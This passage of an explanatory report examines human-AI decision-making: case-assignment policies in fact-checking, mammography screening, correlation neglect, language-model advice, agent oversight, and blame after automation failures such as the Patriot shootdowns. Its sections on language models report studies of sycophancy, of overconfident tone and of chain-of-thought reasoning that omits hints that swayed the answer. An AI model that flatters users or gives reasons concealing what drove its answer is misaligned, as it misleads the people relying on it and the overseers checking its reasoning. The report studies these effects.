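The systems tested are also old by now. Better AI should outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern from these experiments holds, people assisted by it would make more accurate decisions, but the pair would less often outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

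### Deciding which cases to hand over

A designer can let the AI decide some cases alone instead of having it advise a person on every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for choosing those cases and tests it on fact-checking.

The method starts with an AI that gives a calibrated probability, x, that a statement is true. Calibrated means that of all the statements it rates at 80%, about 80% are true. If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 50% and false when x is below. Its probability of being right is then the larger of x and 1 − x, so it is right 81% of the time when x is 81% and 76% of the time when x is 24%.

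The designer then measures V(x), the chance that a person who sees the probability x classifies the statement correctly. The AI should decide alone when max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), and the person should decide the other cases. The table applies this rule to some of the values that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
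|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

People who used the AI's advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI, since they could always copy its answer. Wherever V(x) falls below max(x, 1 − x), people are overruling the AI when they shouldn't.

The method doesn't require a theory of why people respond as they do, but it assumes that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the rule the designer used to pick the cases. This assumption tends to fail when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. In this experiment the overlap was small, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.20 between the judgements of unaided people and those of the AI.

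### Five policies for fact-checking

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, as about two-thirds of them were. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They also saw an estimate of the probability that each statement was true from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI language model, which had no internet access. From the participants' answers, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) and concluded that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

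They then predicted the accuracy of five policies and tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under every policy. The last column shows the average time people spent per statement, including statements that the AI decided alone.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; person decides the rest and sees the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
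| AI decides when confident; person decides the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides everything and sees the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Person decides everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time, so the best policy achieved complementarity, by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they judged raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance, and took more time. People who decided everything with the AI's advice did much better than people without it, but slightly worse than the AI alone, as in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

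The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

The three-signal policy sorts statements into likely false, uncertain and likely true, like a traffic light, and shows people only the average probability for the group (24%, 57% or 81%). People were as accurate with these three numbers as with the exact probability, so a designer could simplify the display this way. But they spent just as long on each statement, so the simpler display did not measurably reduce their work. Participants saw numbers without colours or labels, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to an actual red or green light.

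Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, which could search the web. They ran no new experiment with people, but kept the V(x) they had measured in 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's on 5,000 of the statements. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but it would beat Sol alone by less than half a percentage point. The same calculation gave a gain of about 2.3 points for GPT-4o.

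People who decided everything with Sol's advice would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time, 3.4 points below the 86.4% Sol scored alone. This estimate assumes that people would treat an 81% from Sol as they treated an 81% from GPT-4o. They might defer more to a model with a better reputation, which would narrow the gap. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database.

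### Overconfidence and effort

People in the fact-checking experiment combined advice badly mainly because they were too sure of their own evidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1 points.

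Professionals may weigh evidence differently from amateurs. The researchers estimate how much weight people give to their own evidence and to the AI's probability, where 1 is correct if the two sources are independent. The amateurs in their experiment gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's probability 0.8. Radiologists in an earlier experiment gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI's probability 0.26, so they slightly underweighted their own evidence and greatly underweighted the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experts know their own abilities better than amateurs do. If so, the two groups would need different remedies, because telling the amateurs to trust the AI more would not correct their larger error, which is giving too much weight to their own evidence.

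People also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave even odds. This did little harm overall, but among statements the AI rated as probably false, the share that people would have judged correctly on their own evidence fell by nearly three percentage points.

Where people have little evidence of their own, they may follow an AI too readily. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using hard questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, they almost stopped declining, gave correct answers about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was wrong by design, these experiments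 can't show whether access to AI does more harm than good. But they do show that a person who would have admitted ignorance may give a wrong answer instead, an effect that is hidden when participants have to choose between true and false.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and an AI is reassuring only if they relied on different evidence. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is a mistake called correlation neglect. The Danish doctors made this mistake when they counted the dipstick result twice.

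Suppose a doctor initially thinks an infection is as likely as not. A urine test favours infection by 3 to 1, but the patient's symptoms count against it by 5 to 1. Together they give odds of infection of 3 to 5, or a probability of about 38%, so the doctor does not treat. An AI that has seen only the test then reports odds of 3 to 1. If the doctor takes this as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 5, or about 64%, and the doctor treats. The AI interpreted the test correctly, but its advice worsened the decision because the doctor counted the test twice.

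*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus the harm from using it badly. A follow-up by the same team, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), calculates when the harm exceeds the value. It treats evidence as a collection of equally informative clues and defines the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

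When a person ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, the result depends on the ratio of the AI's evidence to the person's. If the ratio is below 2λ − 1, the advice makes the person's decisions worse. If it is above (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) ÷ (4λ), the AI alone does best. Between these limits, the pair does better than either alone.

| Overlap (λ) | Advice does harm if the AI has less than | AI alone does best if it has more than |
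|---|---|---|
| 50% | (never harmful) | 1.62 times the person's evidence |
| 75% | 0.50 times the person's evidence | 1.22 times |
| 90% | 0.80 times the person's evidence | 1.07 times |

As the overlap between the person's information and the AI's grows, the range of AI systems that allow complementarity narrows. An AI that adds information the person lacks can therefore be a better adviser than a more accurate one that repeats what they know. In this model, distrust can also protect people, because they double count less when they give redundant advice less weight, but they also gain less from a strong AI.

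There is less evidence that this happens in practice than the publicity suggests. In *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's news office, Zewe (2026) presents as a key finding that people can do worse when they don't realise that the AI is telling them something they already know. Kong and colleagues derived that result mathematically. They also analysed existing data in which 315 online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, so double counting could do little harm. The data also show that the workers did not completely ignore the overlap.

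The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Even so, their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o they reached 85%, below the 88% it achieved alone. With Llama-3.1-8b they reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% it achieved alone.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled each disagreement from the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With the weaker model, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The researchers think the workers did better here because they could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

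These workers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the fact-checkers saw the AI's probability first and gave it nearly full weight. This fits the conjecture that people hold on to opinions they have already stated, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

The best-known field test of assigning cases by AI score is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Its researchers randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every exam, or to screening with the AI program Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, exams that Transpara scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and exams it scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could also use the program's output while reading the exams.

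*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard screening found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the later figures as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. The design implies a similar reduction. If a tenth of exams get two readings and the rest get one, 100 exams need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

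Finding more cancers is not always beneficial, because some would never have harmed the woman. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result but before the next round. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, and the trial aimed to show that the rate was no worse with AI, so the result is better evidence that one radiologist using AI can safely replace two for most exams than that AI prevents interval cancers.

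MASAI does not show that radiologists and the program do better together than either alone, because no group of women had their exams read by the program alone. The program both marked the images and assigned the exams, so either could explain the extra cancers found. Its sorting is also imperfect. In a retrospective comparison, version 1.7, which the trial used, scored 87.1% of screen-detected cancers at 10. A service that sorted exams as the trial did would have sent the other 12.9% to a single radiologist. Version 2.1 scored 93.5% of screen-detected cancers at 10, but both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

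### What accuracy leaves out

Overall accuracy counts every error equally, which suits fact-checking better than medicine. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that clears everyone is right 99.4% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues' method can work with a different goal, but someone must first set that goal, for example by deciding how many needless recalls to accept to find one more cancer.

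An average can also hide poor accuracy in rare cases. Suppose a program is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Its accuracy in those cases might be 92% for most patients but 52% for the one in twenty who have an unusual condition. A rule that automates confident cases would let the program decide for all these patients. It would be wrong for nearly half of those with the unusual condition, and no doctor would review their cases and notice the errors.

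The fact-checking experiment also could not measure the value of what only the person knows, because everything needed to settle each statement was on Wikipedia. In a parole hearing, for example, a prisoner might tell the board about a job offer that is missing from the file.

People may also have a claim to a decision from someone who can hear their objections and give reasons, even if a program would be right more often. Some laws require a person's involvement, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a useful standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out automation. Measuring V(x) then shows how much that involvement reduces accuracy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, giving people the final say over every statement lowers accuracy by an estimated 3.4 points. That is a lot to give up when checking facts from Wikipedia. It might be worth giving up in a parole hearing, provided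 the board members are willing to depart from the program's advice when they hear information the program didn't have.

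## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw only a number from GPT-4o, but someone who asks it a question directly gets a few paragraphs. GPT-4o is a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to answer questions. Transpara is a classifier and returns only marks and scores.

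A language model's advice differs from a classifier's score in four ways. The advice is fluent prose. The model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may not reflect how it reached the answer. The user's wording shapes the answer, and the model may tend to agree with the user.

### Fluent advice

A language model can supply a diagnosis, an argument for it and a list of further tests, much as a colleague would in a note. But a clear, well-organised note from a language model is weaker evidence of competence than one from a person, because the model can write equally well when it is wrong.

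*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of how physicians handle such errors. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

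| Outcome | No planted errors | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which neither group saw a planted error. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss in those cases was twice the average, or about 37 points for the top diagnosis. That is a large effect given that reading the advice was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it.

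Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in this trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. No group worked without AI either, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. The 14-point loss is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where a good model should be wrong in far fewer than half the cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help.

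Being able to consult AI also made people less willing to admit ignorance in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always fail. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, these rates were 44% and 3%.

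Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. In one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Paying participants 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped somewhat. Those with AI consulted it less often and gave more right answers, though their accuracy never exceeded 17%. But they declined to answer no more than 8% of the questions, while people with the same incentives but no AI declined 21% to 41%.

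Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. But participants presumably didn't know it was wrong. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays on average if you are more likely to be right than wrong, and someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right might reasonably expect to be right. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all missed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

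### Generated reasons

A language model can give reasons for its answers on request, without an added explanation procedure. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought may leave out something that changed the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint says that a Stanford professor thinks a particular answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.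 The reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

Those models are now old, and the test is open to dispute. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint that did not influence its answer. Similarly, a doctor's notes may omit the chance remark that first made her think of a diagnosis but still give the reasons that convinced her.

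For a person taking advice, it matters more whether the reasons help expose a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the solution themselves. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The paper calls them "persuasive but not informative". People who could check a step against other information might have done better, as participants in the vehicle experiments did when the map showed what the program had missed.

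Citations can also persuade people of a wrong answer, even though they seem to offer such a check because the source exists outside the model. In the study of 46 physicians, participants judged whether each answer's cited sources supported it.

| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
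| Physician right, model wrong: physician keeps the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians made good changes of mind 43 percentage points more often, and bad ones 57 points more often, when a citation supported the model's answer. If the citations caused these differences, they improved decisions overall only where the model was right in more than 57% of its disagreements with physicians. The citations may not have caused all of the difference, because the physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive, and those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

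### The user's words

Transpara receives the whole mammogram regardless of what the radiologist thinks of it. A chatbot often receives only what the user types, and a patient may not know which symptoms matter.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants played the patient, chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

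| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had left something out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users added more later in only seven of those 16. Some users got narrow answers because they asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

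Participants left about half of the useful suggestions from the conversation out of their final answers. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions on average, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The advice could also change for little reason. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

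The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and much better models have appeared since. But more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the facts. A model that asked the right questions and ended with one clear recommendation might have helped more. The participants were acting from a script, and someone really in pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse.

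A user's message can also contain a false assumption. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to health questions that contained misconceptions. If a patient's question assumed a lymphoma diagnosis, for example, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking about other symptoms, which a doctor would normally do. Even when a model corrected the patient, the correction could be hard to find. The physicians looked at ten answers in which GPT-5 addressed a false assumption, and in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

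### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user seems to believe, even when it is false. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models acted as clinicians while a patient pressed a mistaken diagnosis over three turns of conversation. The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when the mistaken diagnosis resembled the right one.

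Under pressure, one recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7% of these close cases but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. A test that counted only agreement with the patient would have missed most of these changes.

Doctors can influence a model in the same way. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that a physician's wrong answer swayed models more when the physician claimed senior authority. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' arguments can make a model's recommendations better or worse. So a doctor who mentions her suspicion before asking for a second opinion may get her own opinion back. If she takes this as independent support, she counts her own opinion twice, which is a case of correlation neglect.

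In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that even a perfectly logical person can be misled in this way. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was "all three numbers are even". After participants stated a guess, a chatbot gave them another example.

Suppose the rule is "even numbers", someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. Suppose also that only one in 20 sets of three even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot picked at random from the sets that fit the rule, it would be 20 times likelier to offer one that rises by two if the guess were right than if the rule were just "even numbers", so the person should become more confident in the guess. But if the chatbot picked the example to suit the guess, it would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is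 no evidence for the guess.

When examples were chosen at random, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose examples in its default manner, 5.9% did, about the same as when the researchers told it to confirm participants' guesses (8.4%). Examples that merely illustrated their guesses made participants less likely to find the rule, even without flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a much more benign effect. About 1,500 people faced choices drawn from 30 tasks, including investing, giving to strangers and estimating taxes. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbots were sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between people who had leaned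 opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. A version told to be more supportive narrowed the gap less, so sycophancy did have an effect. But even that version left people no further apart than having no conversation did.

The results may differ because people in the number game depended on the chatbot for all their new evidence, which it selected to fit their guess, whereas in the choice tasks a one-sided answer could still contain an argument or a calculation that the person had missed. If so, sycophancy is most dangerous when a user with a firm theory relies on the model for facts. For example, the situation of a patient who is convinced of a rare diagnosis is more like the number game than the choice tasks.

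### Hedged and unhedged answers

People also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. One participant in Bean and colleagues' trial explained a choice by saying, "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A model's tone is often a poor guide to how reliable its answers are. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to sound decisive and seldom soften their claims with words such as "possibly". In one of the older studies it covers, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language.

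In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported slightly more confidence in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6). They were nearly as confident after wrong advice (5.7) as after right advice (5.8), so their confidence was little help in spotting mistakes.

Developers can train a model to hedge more accurately. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports some success, but it evaluates each hedge by how readers interpret it on average, and individual readers differ widely. If a model writes "this is probably a virus", one patient may take that to mean a 60% chance and another 90%. A phrase that is accurate for the average reader can still leave many people too confident or too doubtful.

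It is also unclear whether better-matched wording would improve reliance. The evidence is better for numbers and colours. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

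This is more encouraging than the ship experiment, in which confidence ratings had no detectable effect. Physicians may be better able than those students to act on a warning, because they can work out their own diagnosis. But the planted errors probably made the task easy for the rating system. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but when ChatGPT makes an error naturally, they may make the same one, and the light would then be green. The physicians also received the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, so the trial doesn't show which helped.

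### When the system also acts

Some systems built on language models do more than advise. An agentic system, or agent, plans and carries out a series of steps, such as reading a patient's record, booking a scan and sending a referral. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about such systems. One theme of the interviews was "delegating action without delegating responsibility". The interviewees expected less routine paperwork and better coordination of care, but also new work in monitoring the system, verifying what it had done and dealing with exceptions.

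The interviewees mostly described what they expected, so the study can't show how well clinicians would supervise an agent. But it suggests why clinicians would need more than the reasons for a recommendation. A clinician who is accountable for steps she did not take needs to know what those steps were and have a chance to intervene. The table gives an invented example of an agent that arranges a patient's discharge from hospital.

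| What the display shows | Example | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Booked a blood test for Tuesday and sent a referral to cardiology | Correct or cancel a step |
| Current state | Waiting for the pharmacy; could not open last month's clinic letter | Supply what is missing |
| Next steps | Will send the discharge letter to the family doctor at 4 p.m. | Object before it happens |
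| Points for stopping | Will pause for approval before changing a prescription | Prevent a step that is hard to undo |

The list of actions should come from the booking and referral software's records, because a summary the agent generates may leave out a step.

Deciding how often the agent should stop for approval is harder. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. In practice, one early mistake, such as opening the wrong patient's record, can make every later step wrong. But a clinician who must approve all 20 steps has little reason to check each one carefully, given the effort it takes. It seems better for the agent to stop at a few points where an error would affect later steps or be hard to reverse, such as after it identifies the patient and before it changes a drug.

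An agent's log could also distract a clinician from the patient, as the separate screens in the nuclear simulator may have distracted crews from the plant.

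## Who is responsible when a decision made on AI advice goes wrong?

A clinician may have to answer for a patient's discharge letter that her AI agent sent and she never read. That doesn't settle whether she deserves blame for an error in it, or whether a court would make her or her hospital pay.

Accountability differs from moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame, and from legal liability, which is a duty, enforceable by a court, to pay compensation or accept a penalty. In a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A breach usually means acting as no reasonably careful doctor would.

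Suppose a hospital's records system sends a patient's weight to a dosing program in pounds. The program reads the number as kilograms, and a doctor approves more than double the correct dose. The doctor is accountable because she signed the prescription, but she may deserve little blame if the screen did not show the weight. The hospital may be liable even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes.

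### Knowing and being able to act

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, which *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies to people who oversee AI systems. The epistemic condition is that the person understood, or could have understood, the situation well enough to see what might go wrong. The causal condition is that the person's action or inaction contributed to the result. Someone who could not have changed the result fails the causal condition, even if they are formally listed as responsible.

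Three common features of decision support can weaken both conditions. The examples again concern a doctor and a dosing program.

| Feature | Effect on what the doctor could know | Effect on what the doctor could change |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She cannot see which weight the program used | She can alter the dose but has no reason to |
| Time pressure | She has no time to look up the weight | The nurse gives the drug before she finds the error |
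| Restricted options | She has little reason to study a case she cannot decide | The software lets her approve the dose but not change it |

Ignorance does not excuse a doctor who skipped the training session on the program's known faults, because she could have learned about them there. Lack of time may excuse a doctor, but not the manager who gave her thirty seconds for each prescription. When the person using the program lacked knowledge or time, it often helps to ask who created that situation.

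Both conditions are also matters of degree. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's mark on a tumour had some warning and some power to act, but perhaps less of each than the hospital assumed when it wrote its procedure.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside.

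One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators had to work out the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

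Rules can also put responsibility on the nearest person. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Elish applies this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles, the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings as invalid. It sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

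That case supports the idea less clearly than Three Mile Island does. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information and time to recover, but she argues that years of automated flying, confusing alarms and controls that hid each pilot's actions from the other made it hard for them to use that information.

She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that crumple zones form most easily straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the causes. She chose her examples to illustrate the concept, so they can't show how often operators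 take blame that belongs to others.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at threats. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were enemy ballistic missiles, and the other two were friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Three airmen died. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the 1970s.

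A Patriot control station shows the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The missile icon was therefore the computer's classification, which could be wrong, but a hurried crew might have taken it for a direct observation.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and so as a threat to the battery itself. The aircraft carried equipment that should have answered a coded challenge and identified it as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

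The crew could therefore have changed the outcome, but they had little sign that the classification was wrong. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing fire for the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. The officer could have prevented the shot, but he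 either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

False alarms were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the period when Patriot units engaged nine missiles. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

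### Where the inquiries placed the fault

The British inquiry identified several contributory factors. Those listed in the Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* include the system's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

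The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls: poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor connections between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Training exercises had already exposed the identification problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

A US Army board of inquiry was harsher on an individual, recommending a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the reasoning hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it has happened. The board also criticised the Army, calling the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army acknowledged in a briefing, reported in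 Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let crews' skills in tracking aircraft decline.

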